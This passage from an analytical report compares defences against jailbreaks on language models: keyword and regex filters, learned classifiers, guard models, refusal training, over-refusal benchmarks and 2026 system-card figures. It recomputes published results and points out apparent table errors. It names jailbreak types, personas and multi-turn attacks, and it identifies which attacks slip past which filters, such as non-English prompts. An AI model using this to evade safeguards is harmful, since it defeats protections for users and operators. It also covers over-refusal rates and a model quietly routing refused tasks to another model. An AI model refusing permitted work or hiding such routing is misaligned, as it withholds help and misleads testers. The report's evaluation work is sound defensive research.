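| GPT-2, fine-tuned | small trained classifier | 85.9% | 0.3% | 75.5% | 1.2% |
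| BERT, fine-tuned | small trained classifier | 91.7% | 0.5% | 74.7% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | small trained classifier | 96.3% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | harm categories | 17.1% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | attack detector | about 20% | about 0.07% | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| Protect AI v2 | attack detector | 21.7% | 0.6% | 55.1% | 1.5% |
| LangKit injection detection | similarity to known jailbreaks | 40.6% | 1.9% | 65.4% | 1.6% |
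| Perplexity filter | improbable text | 9.1% | 9.7% | 0.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | guard model | 73.3% | 0.8% | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | guard model | 91.6% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| Vicuna-13b | its own refusals | 63.7% | 4.8% | 45.7% | 8.8% |
| SmoothLLM | refusals of altered copies of the prompt | 74.5% | 15.0% | 55.9% | 19.2% |
| LangKit proactive defence | whether the model still obeys a test instruction | 66.5% | 7.5% | 61.4% | 13.8% |
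| NeMo-style check | Vicuna-13b as judge | 84.7% | 36.3% | 51.9% | 62.5% |

(The new-source FPRs for the perplexity filter and the NeMo-style check come from the printed accuracy, because their precision is so low that rounding distorts it. Azure's main-set figures are an inference, explained below.)

On the main set, the random forest caught 61.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 6 of the 9,543 harmless ones. OpenAI's service caught 17.1% and wrongly flagged about 9. Granite Guardian caught far more harmful prompts than either, but wrongly flagged about 177 harmless ones. Vicuna refused roughly the same share of harmful prompts as the forest caught, but also refused about 459 harmless ones.

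The forest had a large advantage, though, because Zizzo and colleagues trained it on 80% of the same collections that supplied the main set. Two of those collections, AART (3,224 prompts) and SAP (1,600 prompts), consist mostly of machine-written prompts, and each collection used a single method to produce them. A classifier trained on four fifths of such a collection will recognise the rest partly by its style. On new sources the forest's detection rate dropped by about a third, to 39.6%, but it flagged only about 2 of 10,327 harmless prompts.

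The fairest comparison in the table is between the forest and DeBERTa, a small language model, because both learned from the same prompts. DeBERTa takes account of how words fit together, and it caught 91.0% on new sources. Its FPR there was 2.9%, much higher than the forest's, so some of the gap in detection may come from where each threshold fell. But DeBERTa also had the better AUROC on new sources, 0.976 to the forest's 0.951.

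### How the choice of prompts moves the scores

The new-source prompts are unseen only for the four classifiers that Zizzo and colleagues trained themselves. For the rest, the new-source set is just a different mixture of prompts. Detection on it rose sharply for Azure's jailbreak endpoint, Protect AI and LangKit's injection detector, but fell for OpenAI's service and Llama Guard 2.

The mix of prompts in each set probably explains this. More than half of the main set's harmful prompts seem to come from collections of harmful questions and instructions with little disguise. The new-source set has a larger share of jailbreak templates that people shared online or tried on a public chatbot. Attack detectors and content classifiers each did better on the set with more of what they were built to detect. Granite Guardian, which was trained to detect both jailbreaks and harmful content, had nearly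 the same detection rate on both sets.

The main set also puts OpenAI's service at a particular disadvantage because it includes prompts from an educational game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. Those prompts are attacks, but they fit none of the service's harm categories. The service also missed some harmful prompts because of its threshold. Its AUROC was 0.864 on the main set and 0.905 on new sources, so a lower threshold would have caught more harmful prompts but produced more false positives.

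Vicuna's figures need a correction that can't be quantified. The main set includes attacks that software optimised against Vicuna itself, revising each prompt until Vicuna stopped refusing. These prompts are almost certain to count as misses, but they make up only about a twentieth of the harmful prompts.

Refusals were also counted by word matching. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained any of 13 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "I do not" and "Hello!". A helpful answer that opens with "Hello!" would therefore count as a refusal, so some of Vicuna's false positives may not be refusals. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a worse case, a keyword score for harmful answers. The score's keyword list matches parts of words, so "harm" matches "harmless". A refusal that calls the request harmful and illegal scores 30, while a dangerous answer that uses none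 of the listed words scores 0.

Vicuna also appears in the table as the judge in the NeMo-style check, where it was used to check whether the user's message complied with a company policy. Detection on the main set rose from 63.7% to 84.7%, but the false positive rate rose from 4.8% to 36.3%. On new sources, it flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. The policy forbade messages containing code or garbled language, which must account for some of the false positives. Vicuna was also a weak model by later standards.

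Much of this does not show in accuracy or F1 scores. On the new-source set, Granite Guardian caught 94.4% of the attacks, but its accuracy was 94.8%, below the 96.5% that a filter would get by flagging nothing. Its F1 score was 0.560, about the same as the random forest's 0.565, although the forest missed three in five attacks.

Word matching was also fast. The forest took 14 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. Llama Guard 2 took 141 milliseconds and Granite Guardian nearly a second, both on a graphics card. Vicuna took 5.6 seconds, but it was writing a full answer, which a chatbot has to do anyway.

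### Two rows that look wrong

Zizzo and colleagues also print a table that combines the two sets, for a total of 2,220 harmful and 19,870 harmless prompts. Its recall figures agree with those in the separate tables for nine of the 11 defences, but not for OpenAI and Azure.

In the separate tables, OpenAI's service caught about 315 harmful prompts in the main set and 28 in the new-source set, a total of 343 out of 2,220 (15.5%). The combined table gives 84.5%, which is 100% minus 15.5%, so someone probably swapped the "flagged" and "passed" labels. The other numbers in the row support this. With the labels swapped, the service would have flagged 1,877 harmful prompts and 19,846 harmless ones, which gives the precision of 0.086, accuracy of 0.086 and F1 of 0.157 shown in the table. With the correct labels, precision would be about 0.93 and accuracy about 0.91.

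Azure's row in the main-set table was probably copied from the new-source table, because all the figures are identical. Recall of 0.585 and precision of 0.88 would give an accuracy of 0.920 on the main set, but the table lists 0.983, which fits only the new-source set.

The missing values can be estimated from the combined table, which gives Azure a recall of 0.264, or about 586 harmful prompts caught. About 220 of those belong to the new-source set, which leaves 366 of 1,844 in the main set, a detection rate near 20%. The same subtraction leaves about 7 false positives, or 0.07%. Both corrections are inferences from the printed numbers, but the figures of 84.5% for OpenAI and 58.5% for Azure on the main set are probably wrong.

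### Hand-written patterns

No published experiment seems to have tested a hand-written list of harmful words on both jailbreak and harmless prompts and compared it with the other defences. Existing tests use patterns that match the wording of attacks, and most of them concern prompt injection.

Patterns like these catch almost no plain harmful requests. The keyword rules in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) look for typical jailbreak wording, such as the names of well-known personas, and matched none of 50 requests sampled from AdvBench. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested regular expressions for injection phrases and shell commands on five collections of mostly plain requests. The filter caught 1 of 3,196 harmful prompts and flagged none of 100 harmless ones. Safety-trained models refuse nearly all of AdvBench without a filter,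 so the misses matter less than they seem to.

Those 100 harmless prompts make the filter look safer than it was. When Majhi and colleagues put it in front of a learned classifier, on a test that mixed jailbreaks and harmless prompts from nine sources, F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.909. They don't report which errors caused the drop. If the filter can only block prompts, and nothing else in the system changed, it must have added between 400 and 570 false positives among the 2,756 harmless prompts, or 15% to 21%. Some of the harmless prompts probably came from the same online communities as the jailbreaks and shared their phrasing.

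Results on injections vary widely. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) reports that 75 hand-written patterns caught 14.1% of injections with a precision of 99.2%. These figures can't both come from the stated test set of 248 attacks and 276 harmless prompts. Catching 14.1% of the attacks means catching 35, so precision would be 100% with no false positives and 97.2% with one. Still, the patterns missed most attacks and rarely flagged harmless prompts.

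Corll compared them with two learned detectors on what was meant to be the same set. Meta's smallest Prompt Guard 2 model caught 44.4% of the attacks and flagged 14 of the 276 harmless prompts (5.1%). A simple linear model that adds up weights for fragments of three to five characters caught 96.0% and flagged 31 (11.2%). Unlike Prompt Guard 2, the linear model and the IBM forest had been trained on data from the same kinds of source as the test prompts.

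The linear model did badly on harmless text about attacks, an example of the use–mention problem. Corll ran it on 2,386 security documents, such as white papers that quote injections to explain them, and it flagged 51.9%. Prompt Guard 2, which takes context into account, flagged less than half as many, but it still flagged 21.3%.

Other pattern lists have caught far more. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a baseline of regular expressions caught 68.8% of injections hidden in retrieved documents and wrongly flagged 12.9% of the harmless ones. Protect AI's detector did better on both counts, at 88.8% and 7.0%. An early version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 90.0% but flagged 69.0% of the harmless documents, apparently because ordinary how-to text is full of commands. That many false alarms arguably made it less usable than the regular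 expressions on this test.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detection engine that gets much of its recall from regular expressions. The engine caught 22 of 30 injections in business documents and flagged 2 of 20 harmless documents. It caught all 18 attacks that tried to steal data, change the model's role or misuse its tools, but only 1 of 6 that tried to extract the system prompt. Another of its detectors caught none of the injections in these new documents, despite a perfect F1 on the developer's own synthetic test.

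Detection rates for word matching range from 14% to 73%, probably mainly because the tests differ in how many attacks use stock phrases. An author who has seen the test prompts can also write patterns to fit them. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a test on legal contracts, avoids this by taking its five baseline patterns from published attack phrases before scoring any text. Maiorano found that even a list that wasn't fitted to the test prompts catches fewer attacks when they are reworded.

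### Patterns written by a language model

Someone has to keep extending a blocklist, and a language model could do that work. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* as one of five ways to react quickly to new jailbreaks. They began with three chat models, each with Llama Guard 2 checking its prompts, and attacked them with six jailbreak strategies. They gave each defence a few successful examples of every strategy.

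A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, keeping the method but changing the harmful request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a regular expression for each example and each imitation, with up to five attempts at each. The software rejected any pattern that failed to match its jailbreak or that matched a prompt from a fixed harmless set. The defence then blocked any prompt that matched an accepted pattern. Because there were five or six thousand jailbreaks and imitations, the list of patterns could be far longer than a person would want to write.

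Patterns based on one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of those strategies more than 15-fold. The test prompts asked for different harmful things from the examples, so the patterns must have matched the form of the attacks and not their subjects.

The regular expressions did noticeably worse on altered versions of the same strategies, though still better than the system without them. A version of Llama Guard 2 that the team fine-tuned on the same examples did much better. After one example per strategy, it reduced attack success by 99.6% on the familiar attacks and by 93.6% on the altered ones. Because both defences learned from the same material, the difference is good evidence that patterns generalise less well than a trained guard model. The imitations also helped, roughly halving the attack success rate that remained with regular expressions and cutting it from 12%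 to about 1.3% with the fine-tuned guard.

All five methods made the systems refuse more ordinary prompts. Peng, Michael and colleagues call the increase acceptable, and it was smallest for the fine-tuned guard. Their ordinary prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, after two moderation tools had filtered out inappropriate content. That filtering would have removed many of the harmless prompts that a regular expression is most likely to block. The prompts used to remove bad regular expressions also came from WildChat. For both reasons, the regular expressions might well block more ordinary prompts on another service.

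### Learned word lists and unfamiliar attacks

The IBM forest lost about a third of its detection rate on new sources. Majhi and colleagues found a much larger drop. Their best word-based classifier, LightGBM, uses decision trees on the frequencies of words and letter fragments. When its training and test prompts came from the same nine sources, it caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2.5% of the harmless ones. IBM's two-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, which was not trained on prompts from those sources, caught 95.2% of the harmful prompts but flagged 64.5% of the harmless ones.

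They then trained the classifiers on four sources, made up largely of jailbreak templates, and tested them on the other five, which hold mostly plain requests. LightGBM's detection rate fell to 26.0%, and a random forest's fell from 94.1% to 6.0%. In a layered system that sends only low-confidence cases on to a slower model, the classifier labelled 72.2% of the new harmful prompts harmless with high confidence, so the system let them through.

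Larger neural classifiers caught more harmful prompts than LightGBM but also flagged more harmless ones. Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on the same four sources, caught 66.5% of the harmful prompts. Judging from its precision, it also flagged about 20 of the 100 harmless ones, compared with about 3 for LightGBM. Mamba-130M, a small neural model of a different design, caught 97.5% and flagged about 41. It may have been trained on the sources that were meant to be new to it, since all its results seem to come from one trained copy.

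The paper reports that the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of zero on both tests, which is hard to believe. Majhi and colleagues explain that the model's harm categories don't cover attacks that merely override instructions. That could explain why it missed many of the templates, but the five new sources consist largely of direct requests for harmful help, which Llama Guard is designed to detect, so a fault in the test set-up seems more likely.

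Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested novelty in a different way, by withholding whole types of jailbreak from training. They had 1,483 jailbreak prompts and 13,735 ordinary ones, nearly all from a single collection. With every type present in training, their best word-frequency classifier caught 95.7% of jailbreaks and a fine-tuned BERT model caught 98.3%, averaged over 30 runs. Both figures may be somewhat high because the team added reworded copies of the prompts to the data, and copies of one prompt could have ended up in both the training and test data.

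They then removed one type at a time, trained BERT on the rest and tested it on the missing type:

| Type withheld from training | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Claiming the model is a superior one | 100% |
| Claiming a privileged operating mode | 100% |
| Role-playing a character | 96% |
| Asking the model to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Appealing to ethics | 92% |

These losses are small compared with those in Majhi and colleagues' test, probably because the two tests used "new" to mean different things. Prompts of different types from the same online communities share a good deal of vocabulary, whereas a template and a plain request may share almost none. BERT missed the most prompts among the ethical appeals, which were the least like anything else in the data. Some prompts of the withheld type also probably stayed in the training data under another label, because people had labelled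 only a small part of the data and a classifier with an accuracy of just over 80% labelled the rest. Hawkins and colleagues ran this test only on BERT, so it doesn't measure how well a word list detects a withheld type.

The most frequent keywords in jailbreak prompts were "chatgpt", "ai" and "openai", followed by "prompt", "dan" (a well-known jailbreak persona) and "conversation". "Ethics", "guidelines" and "morality" were also common. Hardly any of these words name a harm, and the prompts they come from discuss the model, its maker and the rules it should ignore. "ChatGPT" was common in ordinary prompts too, and a blocklist containing "openai" or "ethics" would block questions about the company and requests for help with a philosophy essay.

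Word-based detectors have the same weakness when they check answers. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), a word-frequency classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of instructional writing. But only 3 of 16 successful jailbreak answers from one small model contained a phrase such as "start by" or "you should".

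## Tests of refusal training, alone and with a filter added

Testers can count a filter's verdicts directly, but they have to classify a refusal-trained model's answers as refusals, harmful answers or neither. Two teams that classify the same answers differently can report very different attack success rates.

### How testers judge the answers

The simplest way to score an attack is to search the model's answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the attack as successful if none appear. The IBM team scored Vicuna this way. The method takes little compute and is repeatable, but a model can apologise and then help, or withhold help without using a listed phrase. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) describes a version of Llama 2 that called questions such as how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful" instead of answering them. A phrase list would probably count those replies as help.

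Many newer studies use a language model as the judge. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which gave higher scores for more harmful and more detailed help, and counted only the top score of 5 as a successful attack. OpenAI's graders instead check whether an answer contains anything the company's policies disallow. An answer that breaks a policy but is useless to the attacker therefore counts against the model in OpenAI's tests but not in Wang and colleagues'.

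Suppose a model gives these answers to 100 jailbreak prompts:

| Type of answer | Answers | No refusal phrase | Harmful | Scores 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague and useless, but no refusal phrase | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology, then harmful help | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful help without an apology | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| **Attack success rate** | | **40%** | **30%** | **12%** |

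The phrase list gives the highest rate because it counts the vague answers, even though it misses the ten harmful answers that open with an apology.

Model judges make mistakes too. In the system card (safety test report) for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 0.868 for hate, where 1 would mean no disallowed answers. It traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, so the use–mention problem affects grading as well.

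GPT-5.5 then scored 1.000 for hate in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). By then OpenAI had merged hate with harassment, on which GPT-5.5 had previously scored only 0.822. Three older models' scores in the same row match their earlier hate scores to three decimal places, so the row probably mixes two versions of the test. OpenAI warns that graders, datasets and model versions change between cards.

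The choice of prompts can matter as much as the judge. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted an academic jailbreak test called StrongReject and removed the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. Removing them makes it easier to tell good models apart but raises every model's failure rate. A model that fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts has a failure rate of 2%, which becomes 20% if the tester removes 900 prompts that no model failed.

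Testers also choose how many attempts the attacker gets. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an automated attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. If a model had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, it would resist 100 attempts in a row only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but a success rate is still hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

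### Tests of over-refusal

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a newer test of over-refusal, cites an XSTest prompt that asks for Harry Potter's criminal history, in which only the word "criminal" sounds dangerous.

In 2023, Röttger and colleagues found that several leading models refused many safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. They attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words and phrases, much like that of a blocklist. Changing the system prompt altered the models' behaviour, but did not reliably make them safe without also causing needless refusals.

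XSTest is small for comparing today's models, with only 250 safe prompts. A model that refuses 5 of them has an over-refusal rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 5%. It would be hard to distinguish that model from one that refuses 4%.

OR-Bench contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts that look harmful but are meant to be harmless. Their labels are less certain because nobody could easily check that many by hand. Some prompts are also hard to label at all. Cui and colleagues give the example of a shop owner who asks about popular shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. They expect a model to answer, but the same answer would be useful to a shoplifter who claimed to own a shop. A model may refuse because it misinterpreted the prompt or because its developer set a stricter policy.

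Both tests focus on alarming subjects and vocabulary. Neither is designed to cover harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, so a defence that blocked every role-play template might do well on both.

### What the 2026 system cards report

The GPT-5.6 card, from July, reports rates of harmful compliance by category. OpenAI built the test from conversations in its own traffic that its existing models had handled badly, and ran the model without its production filters. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave disallowed answers in 1.3% of conversations about non-violent crime, 6.6% about violent crime and 29.2% about gore. Rates in the other five categories were between 1.8% and 5.5%.

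OpenAI says these error rates don't represent average traffic. For an estimate in the same card, it had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each of a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, then labelled the results automatically. It forecast disallowed sexual content in about 0.07% of replies. The same model's failure rate for sexual content on the difficult conversations was 5.2%, about 75 times higher.

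GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI reports that it performed as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across its safety tests, again without production filters. The main measure is now the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its text. A flat refusal counts as safe, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The rate therefore has to be read alongside an over-refusal rate, which OpenAI gives only as a position on a chart. Astra is better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both axes, but the chart is based on OpenAI's own prompts and can't be compared with XSTest results.

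In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap may overstate the improvement if the results come from OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests. According to the Astra card, those tests use prompts that attacking models wrote to beat earlier GPT models, so earlier models were bound to do badly on them. The 91.5% would then be more useful on its own than as a comparison. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them.

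Bao (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 0.980 on prompts about severe biological and chemical threats, compared with 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On dual-use prompts in those fields, meaning requests whose answers have both legitimate and harmful applications, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.971 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.945.

Anthropic summarises its results in words, describing "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That could mean 0.1% or 2%, and the difference matters to a service with millions of harmless requests a day. Anthropic also reports some regressions in how the models handled discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with those by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, so an outside developer who writes a different system prompt may not get the benefit. On the same standard tests, Anthropic calls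 the results for the later Mythos 5.1 mixed compared with Mythos 5.

Developers still have to trade off complying with harmful requests against refusing harmless ones. Anthropic found that, in cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse with GPT-6.2, released in November, and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A stricter boundary would normally lead to more refusals of harmless requests too. A harmful-compliance score from before such a change can't fairly be paired with an over-refusal score from after it.

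### Partial answers and how to count them

With GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training models to either help or refuse, and adopted a method it calls "safe-completions". The method rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows, based on its answer rather than on a classification of the user's intent. A model trained this way might answer a question about a dangerous chemical reaction by explaining the general principle and the safety precautions but leaving out the quantities. OpenAI found GPT-5 safer than o3, an earlier refusal-trained model, especially on dual-use prompts, and considerably more helpful. It also found that GPT-5's failures were less severe.

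This is probably better for users, but it means answers can no longer be counted simply as refusals or compliance. The partial answer about the reaction contains no refusal phrase, so a phrase list would count it as a successful attack, while a policy grader would count it as safe. In a test of over-refusal, the same answer might count as help if the user wanted the principle and as a refusal if the user legitimately needed the quantities. OpenAI's account of over-refusal in Astra includes needless caveats and judgemental remarks as well as refusals, so it is a broader measure than XSTest's.

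Claude Fable 5 could hand a request that it wouldn't answer to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how outside testers dealt with this. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable 5's scores. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that the switch to the older model appeared only in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could have missed it.

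The refusal rate may also depend on the user. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can be more conservative with users flagged as potentially high risk. A test from an ordinary account would therefore measure only one of Astra's refusal rates.

### Adding a filter to a model that refuses

A model's refusals can also weaken without warning from one version to the next. In the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, an early version with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in one misuse test, although the corresponding version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. Every version with the full production safeguards refused, so the filter compensated for the fault in the model. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

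Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed data on how much a filter adds in general, which is harder to measure. They tested two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the weaker Vicuna-13b, against nine attacks. Three were fixed sets of prompts: 1,000 jailbreak prompts shared online, 315 harmful prompts in Bengali and 600 prompts for a multi-turn attack called ActorAttack. The other six were automated attacks based on the same 100 harmful requests. For harmless prompts, they used 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench.

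Several of their defences are new to this report. WildGuard is an open guard model, and GuardReasoner is a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict. SelfDefend has a second language model check the prompt, either by looking for harmful passages ("direct") or by first summarising what the user wants ("intent"). GradSafe and GradientCuff use gradients, which measure how a small change to the prompt or the model's weights would change the output.

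| Defence | What it checks | Attack prompts passed (Llama-3) | Mean ASR, Llama-3 | Mean ASR, Vicuna | OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 23.7% | 62.3% | |
| GuardReasoner | prompt | 28.0% | 13.5% | 15.6% | about 10% |
| GuardReasoner | answer | | 14.1% | 19.2% | about 2% |
| WildGuard | prompt | 35.2% | 14.3% | 18.5% | about 12% |
| GradientCuff | model's gradients | 26.9% | 14.8% | 41.1% | about 10% |
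| SelfDefend (intent) | prompt | 36.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% | about 9% |
| WildGuard | answer | | 15.8% | 22.5% | about 2% |
| SelfDefend (direct) | prompt | 42.5% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 22.1% |
| Prompt Guard | prompt | 59.7% | 16.3% | 34.3% | about 2% |
| GradSafe | model's gradients | 64.0% | 22.4% | 63.9% | about 3% |
| Llama Guard | answer | | 22.5% | 50.3% | about 1% |
| Llama Guard | prompt | 70.4% | 22.7% | 50.6% | about 5% |
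| Perplexity filter | prompt | 95.8% | 23.9% | 57.0% | about 0% |
| SmoothLLM | altered copies | 49.0% | 30.3% | 53.7% | about 11% |

(The paper prints a mean of 64.9% for Vicuna alone, but its nine rates average 62.3%. The approximate false-positive rates are worked back from a chart that rescales them between the lowest and the highest, on the assumption that the lowest was close to zero. They could be up to about three points too low.)

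The best filter lowered mean ASR by about ten percentage points on Llama-3-8B and by 47 on Vicuna. The drop was larger on Vicuna because it gives far more harmful answers without a filter. With WildGuard checking its prompts, Vicuna had a lower mean ASR than unfiltered Llama-3-8B, but WildGuard also blocked roughly one OR-Bench prompt in eight.

One attack, X-Teaming, has a large effect on these means. It uses several cooperating models to plan and revise an attack over a whole conversation, and it succeeded against Llama-3-8B 91% of the time. GradientCuff was the only filter that brought this rate below 85%. Without X-Teaming, the mean ASR for Llama-3-8B falls to 15.2%, and GuardReasoner on the prompt cuts it to 3.7%. GuardReasoner therefore stopped about three quarters of the successes from the other eight attacks but none of X-Teaming's, so the mean of all nine describes neither result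 well.

Prompt Guard, an early version of Meta's attack detector, was useful even though it let most attacks through. It stopped every prompt in the online collection but passed every Bengali prompt and 94% of the prompts from two automated attacks. Llama-3-8B resisted most of the prompts that got through, and the system's ASR was 16.3%, about the same as with SelfDefend (direct). Vicuna resisted far fewer, and its ASR was ten points higher with Prompt Guard than with SelfDefend. These results support putting an attack detector in front of a model that can refuse plain requests itself. The detector had a low false-positive rate on OR-Bench, but an early version flagged many harmless documents in the prompt-injection test described earlier, so it may not be safe to use everywhere.

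SmoothLLM appears to make Llama-3-8B less safe, raising its mean ASR from 23.7% to 30.3%. The whole increase comes from ActorAttack, whose ASR rises from 22.7% to 89.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM's small changes to the text work mainly on attacks that add strings of characters. That could explain why SmoothLLM doesn't stop ActorAttack, but it hardly explains why a fixed set of prompts would succeed four times as often. SmoothLLM's pass rate for ActorAttack is also listed as 89.3%, and the two rates are identical on Vicuna too, at 87.7%, so the pass rate may have been entered in both places by mistake. If ActorAttack's ASR were the same as without a defence, SmoothLLM's mean on Llama-3-8B would be 22.9%, close to the 23.7% with no filter.

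### Filters that check answers

The table leaves out pass rates for filters that check answers because those rates measure something else. Wang and colleagues count an answer as passed only if it is harmful and the filter misses it, so refusals don't count. Llama Guard's pass rate is lower on answers (22.5%) than on prompts (70.4%) mostly because Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 23.7% of the attacks. The filter let nearly all of those answers through, and on ActorAttack it stopped about 2 of 136.

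WildGuard and GuardReasoner did much better when they checked answers than when they checked prompts, and flagged far fewer OR-Bench prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the filter seeing both sides of the conversation. The model's own refusals may also contribute. If the model refuses a harmless prompt, the filter passes the refusal because it contains nothing harmful. This does not count as a false positive for the filter, but the user still gets no help. Wang and colleagues report how often the filters flagged OR-Bench prompts but not how often the two models refused them, so the over-refusal rate of the complete system is unknown.

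### Whether the model and the filter miss the same prompts

If the model and the filter made their mistakes independently, the share of prompts that defeat both would be a simple product:

P(both fail) = P(model gives a harmful answer) × P(filter passes the prompt)

Wang and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompts from online communities in every run, so their results can be used to check whether the model and the filter fail independently. Llama-3-8B alone gave harmful answers to 78 of the prompts, and Llama Guard passed 563. If these failures were independent, about 44 attacks would succeed against the two combined (0.078 × 0.563 = 0.044), but Wang and colleagues observed 62.

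The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Filter flagged | Filter passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone gave a harmful answer | 16 | 62 | 78 |
| Model alone did not | 421 | 501 | 922 |
| Total | 437 | 563 | 1,000 |

Llama Guard flagged 46% of the prompts that Llama-3-8B handled safely on its own, but only 21% of those that the model answered harmfully. Of the 437 flags, 16 prevented a harmful answer.

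This calculation assumes that the model gave the same answers with and without the filter. It apparently did, since the perplexity filter passed every prompt in the three fixed sets and Llama-3-8B's success rates on them did not change. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The gap of 18 would be more than four standard deviations for 1,000 unrelated prompts, but these prompts combine jailbreak templates with a set of forbidden questions, so many resemble each other and the true margin is smaller.

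The result reverses with Vicuna, which alone gave harmful answers to 474 of the prompts. Llama Guard again passed 563 of all the prompts, so 267 attacks would be expected to succeed if the two defences failed independently, but only 194 did. By flagging the other 437 prompts, Llama Guard prevented 280 harmful answers from Vicuna, compared with 16 from Llama-3-8B.

The same comparison is possible for the other defences that act before the model answers. The numbers below are successful attacks per 1,000 prompts.

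| Defence | Llama-3: predicted | Llama-3: observed | Vicuna: predicted | Vicuna: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44 | 62 | 267 | 194 |
| SelfDefend (direct) | 21 | 20 | 124 | 50 |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 22 | 22 | 136 | 57 |
| WildGuard | 3 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| GradientCuff | 5 | 16 | 166 | 193 |
| GradSafe | 47 | 77 | 471 | 471 |

All four filters that read the prompt did better than predicted with Vicuna, but none clearly did so with Llama-3-8B. A likely explanation is that Vicuna complies with many blatantly harmful requests, which are the easiest for a filter to recognise. The prompts that failed against Vicuna probably include many mild requests, where the filter had little to flag and the judge had no reason to give a 5. Llama-3-8B refuses most of the blatant requests, and the prompts that still succeed against it are harder for both the filter and the model to recognise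 as harmful.

The two gradient-based defences overlap most with Llama-3-8B. GradSafe flagged about 40% of the prompts but stopped only 1 of the 78 that produced harmful answers. GradientCuff let only 58 prompts through, but 16 of them were among the 78. Both defences use the gradients of the model they protect, so if a disguise keeps the model from treating a request as one to refuse, those gradients may contain little for the detector to find.

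The same overlap can occur when prompts are in another language. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to about 14 of the 315 Bengali prompts, and Llama Guard, WildGuard, Prompt Guard and GradSafe missed all of them. WildGuard flagged a fifth of the Bengali prompts, but only ones that Llama-3-8B already answered without harm. With Vicuna, GradientCuff blocked all 315. It may have detected the harm, or it may block nearly anything in Bengali. The false-positive rates can't show which, because they come from AlpacaEval and OR-Bench, which are in English.

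Multiplying a model's failure rate by a filter's pass rate can therefore underestimate or overestimate how many attacks get past both. For Llama Guard, the product is about 30% too low with one model and nearly 40% too high with the other, on the same prompts. It is safer to collect the prompts that already defeat the model and measure the filter on those. A filter that catches half of them gives better protection than one that catches 90% of all attacks but only a fifth of the ones that defeat the model.

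### Attacks that change between runs

The overlap calculation works only for the fixed sets. Wang and colleagues fitted three of the automated attacks to each answering model separately, then tested every filter on the same prompts for that model. Nobody had revised those prompts to get past the filters, so they were easier to block than prompts from an attacker who knew about the filters would be.

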